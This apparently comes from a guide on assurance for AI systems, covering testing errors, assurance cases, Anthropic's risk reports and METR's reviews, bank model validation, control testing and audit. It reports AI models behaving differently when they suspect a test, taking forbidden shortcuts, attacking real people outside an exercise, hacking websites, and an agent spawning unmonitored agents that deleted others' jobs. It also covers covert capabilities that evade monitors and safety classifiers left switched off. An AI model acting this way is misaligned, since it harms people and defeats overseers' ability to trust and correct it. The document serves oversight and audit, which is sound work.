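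At two minutes per answer, a person would take 1,000 hours to grade 30,000 answers, so testers often use another AI model, which also makes mistakes. Suppose the airline's 10,000 conversations contain 60 wrong answers. An automated grader catches 48 of them but also marks 1% of the correct answers as wrong, which adds 99. The total reported is 147 errors, more than twice the true number. With a grader that raises no false alarms but misses half the errors, the total would be 30, and the chatbot would appear to be within the limit.

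Finding no failures is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some. If the grader catches only half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, tells readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a report of no harm. The airline should have people re-grade a random sample of both the passes and the failures.

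Even very experienced developers make mistakes in testing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes for its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not think the errors posed a significant safety risk with that model, but said more capable models would need a higher standard.

Companies increasingly divide work among several AI agents, and a test of one agent may not predict what a team of them will do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The researchers compared programs built by one agent with those built by a team of nine copies of the same model,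 one as manager and eight as coders.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17. A company could not have used either the single-agent results or the team results on one task to predict what would happen on the other.

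Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. In the researchers' statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole program and give all the coders a written safety specification.

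The study covered only one developer's models, and responsibility explained less of the gap on the news task, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. But a company that plans to use a team of agents should test that team with the roles and permissions it will have in practice.

Some models can also recognise that they are in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable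 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

Developers can look inside a model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. Anthropic found that in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, Mythos 5.2 did this and let it influence a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, anyone who uses the audit in a written case for releasing the model cannot tell how much to discount it.

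A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. During an AISI security exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model suspects a test, and thousands more trials of the same kind do not help, because the model may suspect a test in all of them.

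## Building a written case that a system is safe enough

The reasoning for why a system is safe enough to use belongs in the assurance case, because test results do not supply it. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, but prose or a table works just as well for a simple system.

The top claim of the written case is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sub-claims divide it into smaller statements that people can check, and each one needs evidence. The argument explains why the top claim follows if the sub-claims are true. The case also lists the assumptions it relies on without proof and the known reasons why the argument might fail.

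### A case for the refund chatbot

Suppose the airline improves its filter, and the chatbot gets 10 answers wrong in a new test of 5,000 real refund questions. The best estimate of its error rate is 2 per 1,000 and the 95% upper bound is about 3.4, so both are below the limit of 4. The case might look like this:

| Part | Refund chatbot |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The chatbot is safe enough to answer questions about the published refund rules on the airline's website until the review on 1 October |
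| Sub-claim 1 | It gives fewer than 4 wrong refund answers per 1,000 |
| Evidence for 1 | 10 mistakes in 5,000 questions; people re-graded a sample of the results |
| Sub-claim 2 | The filter and the staff review work as well in live service as they did in the test |
| Evidence for 2 | Filter logs; the share of planted mistakes that reviewers caught |
| Sub-claim 3 | The airline repays customers whom the chatbot misleads |
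| Evidence for 3 | Records of last year's complaints and payments |
| Argument | A wrong answer costs a customer money and nothing else, so a low error rate and repayment keep the harm small and correctable |
| Assumptions | The stored copy of the refund policy is current; customers will ask the kinds of question that were in the test |
| Why it might fail | Some misled customers never complain; only 50 test questions came from people using screen readers |

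The top claim covers answering questions and nothing else. If the airline let the chatbot cancel bookings, it would need a new case.

Writing down the argument, even when it seems obvious, lets readers challenge it. For example, a reader can object that a customer who is C$650 short for two months might miss a rent payment, so money is not the only thing at stake. The airline could respond by adding a repayment deadline to sub-claim 3.

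### How one false assumption brings down the top claim

The chatbot, its filter and the staff reviewers all use the same stored copy of the refund policy. Suppose the airline changes a refund rule and updates the website, but nobody updates the stored copy. The chatbot keeps giving answers based on the old rule, and the filter lets them through because they match the stored copy.

If 5% of refund questions are about that rule, the chatbot now gets about 52 of every 1,000 refund questions wrong, 50 of them about the rule. That is 13 times the limit, so sub-claim 1 is false. Sub-claim 2 is also false, because neither the filter nor the reviewers can catch these mistakes. Sub-claim 3 probably fails too, since staff who handle complaints may look at the same old policy and refuse to pay. If it does, nothing supports the top claim, although every test result in the case is still accurate. Running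 the old test again would not help, because its answer key would also be out of date.

Anthropic had a similar problem with a more serious risk. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. The protections it listed included filters that block dangerous requests in real time. But the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap affected contractors and not the general public, so it may not have changed the overall risk much. Still, testing how well a filter blocks dangerous requests provides no evidence about chats where the filter is off.

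The airline could have software compare the stored policy with the website every night. Each important assumption in a case needs a check like this and a person who will act if the check fails.

### Putting a number on confidence

One way to judge a case is to give each sub-claim a probability and combine them. If the risk team is 95% sure of each of the three sub-claims in the chatbot's case, and its doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all three are true is 0.95³, or about 86%. With 20 such sub-claims, the chance would be about 36%.

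The chatbot's three sub-claims, however, all depend on the stored policy. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being false, including a 4% chance that the policy is out of date, which would make all three false. The chance that all three are true is then about 93%. Confirming that the policy is current would raise it to about 97%. Removing every other doubt about the error rate would raise it only to about 94%, so the airline should check the policy first.

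Even 97% would not be the probability that the chatbot is safe enough, because the calculation covers only what is in the case. The case may omit a sub-claim, for instance that the chatbot does not reveal other customers' bookings. The chatbot could also be safe enough for reasons the case does not mention, even if one of the sub-claims is false.

The probabilities are usually somebody's judgement, because nobody can look up the chance that reviewers will stay alert on a busy day. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two NASA researchers, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They showed that the methods could produce implausible results, and found little evidence that the methods would be reliable in practice. The arithmetic is useful for finding the doubt that matters most, but a board should not treat the 93% as a measured error rate.

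Reviewers can also grade the argument in words, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, does in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. For each main claim, METR considers whether the developer has presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. A "significant" issue adds meaningful uncertainty without changing the main conclusion, while a "critical" one makes METR seriously disagree with that conclusion. A reviewer can therefore agree that a risk is low and still mark down the argument for it.

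### Authors who look only for support

The people who write a case often want the system approved. They know the conclusion they are supposed to reach, and even honest writers may collect evidence for it without looking hard for evidence against it. A longer case can make this worse because it looks more thorough and fewer people read it to the end.

The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. Soon after engineers finished it, a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork, and it missed the most important dangers.

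Defenders of assurance cases reply that these faults come from how people write and review the cases. The organisation can ask people who did not write the case to look for flaws in it, and keep a record of their doubts, including those the authors reject. A challenger at the airline might start by asking how the chatbot could mislead a thousand customers in a week. They would soon think of the chatbot giving out an out-of-date policy, which an author collecting test results could easily overlook.

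Anthropic's safety policy said that the company would write an "affirmative case" once its models passed a certain level of capability. The case would identify the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice version for Claude Opus 4, which had not reached that level of capability. The authors called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it estimated the existing risk and did not claim that the risk met a target set in advance. A board that receives such a report still has to compare the estimate with its own tolerance for risk.

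An internal team and METR both challenged the drafts. Anthropic shared unredacted versions with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Both reviews accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though they criticised some of the evidence and reasoning. Bowman and colleagues reported that the exercise led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of how harm could happen. It also supported training changes meant to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Bowman and colleagues published both reviews, although they did not agree with every criticism.

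This is some evidence that challengers find real problems and that a developer will act on them. But it comes from one company's account of its own pilot, and nobody can know what the company would have done without the reviews. The decision also mattered less than usual, because the policy did not yet require a case for Opus 4.

### The argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report

The February 2026 report was the first under a new version of Anthropic's policy, and it covered the company's activities as a whole. It had sections on four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. In each section, Anthropic described how the harm could happen, what its models could do and what protections it had, then gave an overall rating.

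The section on automated research covered AI doing most or all of the work needed to advance a technology. Anthropic feared that very fast progress could give one country or group far more power than others, and that it could be catastrophic if the AI systems doing the research developed dangerous goals. AI that improves AI was a particular concern, because it could speed up many other risks.

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not fully automate AI research or come very close to doing so. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it was the field the company understood best. It considered this short argument enough to rate the risk as very low.

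The evidence was mixed. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 hardest problems in a software-engineering test. It scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tests, so those tasks could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic had said that a score below 0.6 on a second set would rule out the model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company also tracked how fast its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady, but had low confidence in this.

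That left a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether improvements to the software around the model could make it a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The threshold was a probability above 50%, and Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met it. Staff said the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

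### What METR found

METR began its official review in March 2026 and sent Anthropic two versions in late April, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected. Its verdicts on the three central claims were:

| Claim | Reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
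| The risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |

The lowest probability staff could choose in the survey was "less than 50%", so a person who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. Sixteen such answers cannot show that a risk is very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample and a clearer account of how long each person had used the model.

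The survey's wording may have influenced the answers. Staff read in the title and opening lines that the company would use the survey to help decide whether a stricter safety level, ASL-4, applied. The table with the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do.

To clarify answers, Anthropic contacted only the five people who did not initially choose "less than 50%". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on high answers is risky even when everybody behaves well, because it leaves mistakenly low answers uncorrected.

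One of the five never directly said that the probability was below 50%. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering a different question, but still included them in its statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the probability below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR dropped this objection from the second version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

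METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial suggests that answers to such questions can be badly wrong, but not that Anthropic's staff understated the danger, because the programmers overestimated the AI.

The argument itself also had gaps that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry covered models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could do neither, but its main argument dealt only with full automation. METR pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it, for example by writing all the code, running all the experiments and analysing the results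 while people chose the overall direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, which Anthropic had largely assumed.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The model had also been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any field of research that could lead to a catastrophe.

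### A board that reads only the conclusion

A director who read only Anthropic's summary would have learned that the risk was "very low" and that the model was far from fully automating research. The score above 0.6 and the survey details came about 50 pages later. A director who also read the last line of METR's review would have felt even more confident, since METR agreed. Both conclusions may well be right, but a director who read only those passages would not have learned that the report lacked the evidence to support its rating.

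Some of the evidence that persuaded METR came from months of public use, so it did not exist when Anthropic released the model. A board that approved the release on the original argument would have relied mainly on the survey. If the model had been more dangerous than the staff thought, the board might have found out through an accident.

A board that remembers only that the last case reached the right answer may accept the same kind of survey for the next model, even if that model is much more capable. The good result for Opus 4.6 depended on outside tests and later experience with that model, and neither carries over to its successor.

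Directors can avoid this without reading hundreds of pages by asking for a one-page summary. It should give the top claim, the evidence that claim depends on most, the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false, and any reviewer objections that the authors have not resolved. The reviewers should write the part about their objections. For the February report, that page would have shown that the rating depended heavily on 16 people and a question that could not distinguish 1% from 49%.

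### The August 2026 report and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) used eight numbered claims to set out its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that act on objectionable goals or motives. It divided the risk into misalignment the company knew about, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the company's protections would fail to stop.

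The first claim was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan or act without monitors noticing. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the claims one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report* and noted that Anthropic accepted that many of the others would fail if this one were false. Anthropic also listed stronger-than-expected covert capabilities among the limitations of its argument. Readers can therefore see which claim to challenge first, which was much harder with the February section on automated research.

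Mowshowitz thought the first claim was probably true but doubted that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. In 141,006 test runs, models had unintended internet access, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review after similar trouble at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also rejected the claim that the list of possible dangers was sufficient. Anthropic had examined eight specific ways that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, but having answers to those eight is weak evidence about dangers it had not thought of.

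Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Claude may well find errors in a long document, but it is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are safe.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, and the reviewers called it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, as it could with the review of the February section. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

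METR had far more access for its review of the section on automated research. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. A board that read only that the risk was low would have missed METR's view that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

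METR's earlier point about acceleration had become much more important by then. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised METR's findings from inside the company. Capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. People were still directing the research, so an argument that ruled out only full automation would not have covered this acceleration.

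The extra access made it harder for the public to check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on the removed material. Outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but Anthropic's directors can ask to see the removed evidence.

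## Internal validation, control testing and audit

To check the evidence behind a risk report, a board usually relies on people inside the organisation who did not do the work. Validators check whether a model suits its purpose, and control testers check whether its safeguards work. Internal auditors, known as the third line, check whether everyone else is doing their jobs properly.

### How banks validate models

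Banks have long validated their models because they use them to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold against losses. The current US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), divides the work into three parts.

Validators first assess conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design makes sense, by reviewing its assumptions, its data and the developers' own tests. With a loan model, they might ask whether data from years of low unemployment can predict defaults in a recession. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what happened. For example, if the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default, they check how many did. Ongoing monitoring then shows whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

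A validator could examine the refund chatbot in the same way. Checking its conceptual soundness would be the most valuable part, because it might reveal the shared reliance on one stored copy of the refund policy.

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the guidance suggests telling users about its limitations and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Validators should also consider models together, since several may depend on the same data and fail at once.

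The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to make others act. Suppose an analyst at the airline spots the problem with the stored policy, but the head of customer service can ignore the analyst's memo and launch anyway. This is not effective challenge, because the analyst has the expertise and independence but lacks the standing. A board can test for effective challenge by asking which launches the validators delayed or changed in the past year. If there were none, either every model was good enough to launch as planned or the validators are being ignored.

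Models from outside suppliers are harder to validate because the supplier may keep the code and data secret. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to understand how such a model works and to compare its results with real outcomes. Canada's bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes a similar view in *Guideline E-23*. When firms asked what to do about suppliers who would not share enough documentation, OSFI made no exception and told the firms to make sure they got the documentation.

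### What reaches the board

The section on roles and responsibilities in the US guidance does not mention the board. In Canada, senior managers must make sure the board receives appropriate reports on model risk. Under OSFI's guideline, the reviewers send their findings and a recommendation to the person or committee with the authority to approve the model. The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them, or if the people responsible for the model justify using it.

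A board that sees only the word "approved" cannot tell a sound model from a weak one that was approved because someone argued for it. The report should list the model's weaknesses, the compensating measures and the deadline for fixing each weakness. OSFI considers it useful to show senior managers both the inherent and the residual risk. If the inherent risk is high and the residual risk is low, the low residual risk depends heavily on the controls, and the board should ask who has tested them.

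### Which bank rules cover generative AI

SR 11-7, which US regulators issued in 2011, was the standard reference on model risk until SR 26-2 replaced it in April 2026. The UK's equivalent is SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Issued 17 April 2026 | Published 17 May 2023, since updated | Takes effect 1 May 2027 |
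| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Generative AI | Excluded | No exclusion based on technology | Included |

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the same US guidance, says that generative and agentic AI are out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance would therefore not cover a bank's refund chatbot like the airline's. It probably would not cover a filter that simply compared the chatbot's answers with a published policy either, because it does not count fixed, rule-based software as a model. Banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls through their general risk management, but *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (American Banker, 2026) criticizes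 this approach for leaving them to sort out many of the problems themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for examiners that mainly covers generative and agentic AI. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework treats some of the model risk principles as useful for these systems. Banks may have to adapt their checks because a system can answer the same question differently each time, or because its supplier keeps updating it. Neither the framework nor SR 26-2 is binding. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

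The British principles apply to fewer firms (PRA, *PS6/23*, 2023), but they apply whatever technology a firm uses. Financial Institutions News reports that the 2023 version deliberately included factors relevant to AI, and that regulators planned to build on it in 2026. In October 2025, the PRA met 21 firms to discuss how the principles apply to AI and machine learning (PRA, 2025). The clearest answer is from Canada, where firms asked OSFI what it expected for generative AI compared with traditional models, and it replied that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm.

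None of these rules applies to an airline. If it wanted to borrow one, the Canadian guideline would be the best choice, because the airline could apply it to the chatbot without first deciding whether the chatbot counts as a model.

### Testing a control's design and operation

A control can fail because it is poorly designed or because people or software do not carry it out. To test the design, a tester asks whether the control would prevent the harm if it worked as described, and follows one case from start to finish to see whether the description is accurate. To test operating effectiveness, the tester checks whether the control was actually carried out over a period of time.

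Suppose the airline tests its staff review for the six months to 30 June. The rule is that the filter holds any unusual refund answer until a reviewer has compared it with the current policy. The log lists 1,200 held answers. The tester draws 60 at random and checks the times, the reviewer's decision and the policy in force that day. Five of the 60 look like this:

| Answer held | What the log shows | Result |
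|---|---|---|
| 14 January, 10:05 | Reviewer corrected a deadline; reply sent at 10:19 | Pass |
| 2 March, 21:40 | Reply sent at 21:50; first review at 09:10 the next day | Fail |
| 19 April, 11:32 | Reviewer approved a wrong answer after four seconds | Fail |
| 8 May, 22:15 | Reply sent at 22:25; no review | Fail |
| 30 May, 15:20 | Reviewer approved a correct answer after three minutes | Pass |

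Of the 60 cases, 56 pass and four fail, a failure rate of about 7%. Because the sample is so small, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 15%, so the tester cannot report that the review works reliably.

The reasons for the failures are more useful than the failure rate. Three of the four happened after 9 p.m. The tester finds that no reviewers work then, and that the software releases any answer after ten minutes in the queue. This is a design fault that better training for reviewers would not fix. The airline has to hold the answers until morning or pay for an evening shift. The fourth, an answer approved in four seconds, is an operating failure. The airline should find out whether that reviewer had too many cases, and plant mistakes to see whether other reviewers approve answers without reading them.

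The sample can include only cases that reached the log, so the tester compares the log with a separate count. The airline's chat server recorded 25,000 refund questions in the six months, but the filter checked only 24,200 answers. The missing 800 came through the phone app, which a developer had connected directly to the model. Without controls, the chatbot gets 20 answers per 1,000 wrong, so about 16 of those customers received a wrong answer. The overall error rate would rise only from 2 to about 2.6 per 1,000, still below the limit of 4, so someone watching only the average would not notice the problem.

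Software also needs to be tested differently from people. A filter usually treats similar answers the same way until somebody changes its settings, so checking 60 decisions from one afternoon reveals little about the rest of a six-month period. Testers learn more by checking who can switch the filter off, reviewing every change to its settings, and sending a known wrong answer through each channel every day to see whether the filter stops it.

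### The gap in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic had a much larger case of the same problem as the airline's phone app. For about eleven months, the AI classifiers it uses to screen conversations for requests about biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models.

According to The Next Web, the cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging on these platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside suppliers had vetted these people, often not very thoroughly. Without the usual record of suspicious traffic, staff could find a problem only by going back to the raw transcripts.

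The Next Web does not say how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted the company to a different problem on the same platforms, in which a few contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use. Anthropic closed that access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks.

After finding the classifier gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors wrote. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming and 62 from other users. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but The Next Web mentions no random check of ordinary chats that Sonnet 5 had not flagged. Without one, it is hard to know how much the model missed.

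Anthropic still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". (It also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low in August, but for other reasons.) In its February report, it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The revision makes sense even though the review found so little, because a risk rating should reflect what could have happened while the filters were off. Anthropic also concluded that similar undiscovered gaps were more likely than it had thought, which is a reason to trust its other ratings less until somebody has checked for such gaps.

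The simplest check that would have caught the gap is the one the airline's tester used, which was to compare the number of exchanges on each route into the models with the number the classifiers screened. The contractors produced an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day and the classifiers screened none of them, so the comparison would have made the gap obvious on the first day. Somebody could also have found it by sending a daily test message through every route, using harmless text that the classifiers were set to block. Sampling the classifiers' logs would not have worked, because the same flag had switched off the logging.

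Both checks require a complete list of routes. The February report missed the contractors, so a tester who took the list from it would have missed them too. OSFI warns banks that models that staff use outside the normal live environment may be riskier than their ratings suggest, because the controls in the live environment may no longer protect anyone.

Failures in other controls at Anthropic went unnoticed for a long time. *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models. In another case, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents and deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. Staff noticed the deletions and shut it down,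 but less disruptive behavior might have continued for much longer.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Internal auditors do not normally repeat the validators' work. According to the Federal Reserve, their role is to evaluate whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow its policies. At Anthropic, for example, internal auditors would not need to screen contractor chats. They could ask who is supposed to compare the classifier's count with the total traffic, then ask to see the last few comparisons and discover that there were none.

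Internal auditors report directly to the board, so a manager whose work they criticise cannot suppress the findings. The head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan based on the organisation's main risks, and the board approves it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) considered how this could work at the companies that build the most capable models. They found little evidence that assurance at these companies then extended beyond narrow technical questions to governance and organisational controls.

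They divide possible audits into three levels. The last column below applies each to the classifier gap.

| Level | What auditors examine | How quickly the results go out of date | Would it have found the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities; how reliably classifiers block harmful output | Quickly | Probably not, because the tests would run with the classifiers on |
| System | Access, logging, monitoring and response to incidents in live use | More slowly | Yes, if the audit included the contractor platforms |
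| Governance | Who makes decisions, who can overrule them and how problems reach the top | Slowest | Only if auditors asked who could exempt traffic from the classifiers |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they need scarce specialists and can delay releases. A company that did only model-level audits could have excellent evidence about a classifier and still miss that it was not running. The best plan would combine audits at different levels, and system-level audits deserve more attention than they usually get.

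The classifier gap lasted about eleven months, so annual audits could have missed it if it opened just after one and closed just before the next. Gomez and colleagues discuss quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits as alternatives, though more frequent audits take up more of the developers' time. For a control like a classifier, the team that runs it should automate the daily check. Auditors can then confirm a few times a year that the check still covers every route and that somebody responds when it fails.

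The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies another reason to set up this kind of function. As Gomez and colleagues explain, companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing how well they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risks, meaning very large-scale harms from the most capable models. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can decide how to organise this work and whether to use their own staff or outsiders, so internal audit is an obvious way to meet the commitment but not the only one.

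### Whether internal auditors can do the job

In 2024, Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue for internal audit at AI developers. He also noted that few auditors have the specialised technical knowledge and that it is hard for them to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

The lack of skill is a serious problem for some questions. An auditor with an accounting background could not judge whether a model is hiding its abilities from testers. But a competent IT auditor could have found the classifier gap by comparing two counts. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditing skills carry over well to system-level audits. For harder questions, they suggest a team that combines the company's chief audit executive with outside specialists.

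The auditors also need access to logs, code and test results, which increases the chance of a leak. Using the company's own staff reduces that risk but makes independence harder to achieve. With a mixed team, the company can give different people different levels of access. The company should not cite secrecy as a reason to withhold logs from everyone, because auditors who saw only policies and organisation charts would never have discovered that the classifiers were off.

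Internal auditors' independence is hard to secure because the company they audit pays them, and their findings may delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for months. Reporting directly to the board helps only if the board also controls the chief audit executive's appointment, pay and dismissal. If the founders control the board, the auditors may still be reporting to the people whose decisions they are supposed to check.

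A reviewer can have access and skill without providing effective challenge, as Anthropic's use of Claude to review its August report illustrates. The Next Web reports that the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and that the review took 24 minutes. The review found that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and said it would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but published the report anyway. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but a reviewer with enough authority could have delayed the report until the company corrected the section.

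## Outside auditors, certification and levels of assurance

Internal auditors depend on the company for their jobs, and people outside it rarely see their reports. An outside auditor can help with both problems. Customers, insurers and regulators who cannot read a developer's confidential test logs can rely on an independent expert who has read them. An auditor who has worked at several companies can also tell a board when the company's practices are weaker than its competitors', which the company's own staff may not know.

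Besides the fees, an outside review requires staff to answer questions and find documents, may delay a launch, and gives access to more people, any of whom could leak something. For a small system, this is often not worth it. With its improved filter, the refund chatbot gets about 2 answers per 1,000 wrong, which costs customers about C$6,500 a year, so a C$50,000 outside review would cost more than customers would lose in seven years. The tool that ranks 12,000 job applicants is a better candidate because a hidden bias could unfairly keep many people from getting a job, and the airline is unlikely to hear about it from the people it rejected.

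### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants give two main levels of assurance. When they audit a company's annual accounts, they give reasonable assurance. They test the company's controls, compare a sample of transactions with the invoices and ask banks to confirm balances. They then state a positive conclusion, for example that in their opinion the accounts give a true and fair view.

For half-year figures, a company often buys a review, which is cheaper than a full audit and gives limited assurance. The accountant mainly questions managers and looks for inconsistencies in the figures, then concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figures are wrong.

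Suppose the airline wants an outside opinion on the chatbot's error rate. For limited assurance, an auditor might interview the team, read its test report and check that the number of complaints is consistent with the report. For reasonable assurance, an auditor would draw a fresh sample of conversations, have people grade them and test the filter on the website and the phone app. Only the second auditor would be likely to discover that answers in the app bypassed the filter. The first could honestly report finding nothing wrong, and a director who did not know the difference between the two levels might think the opinions were equally strong.

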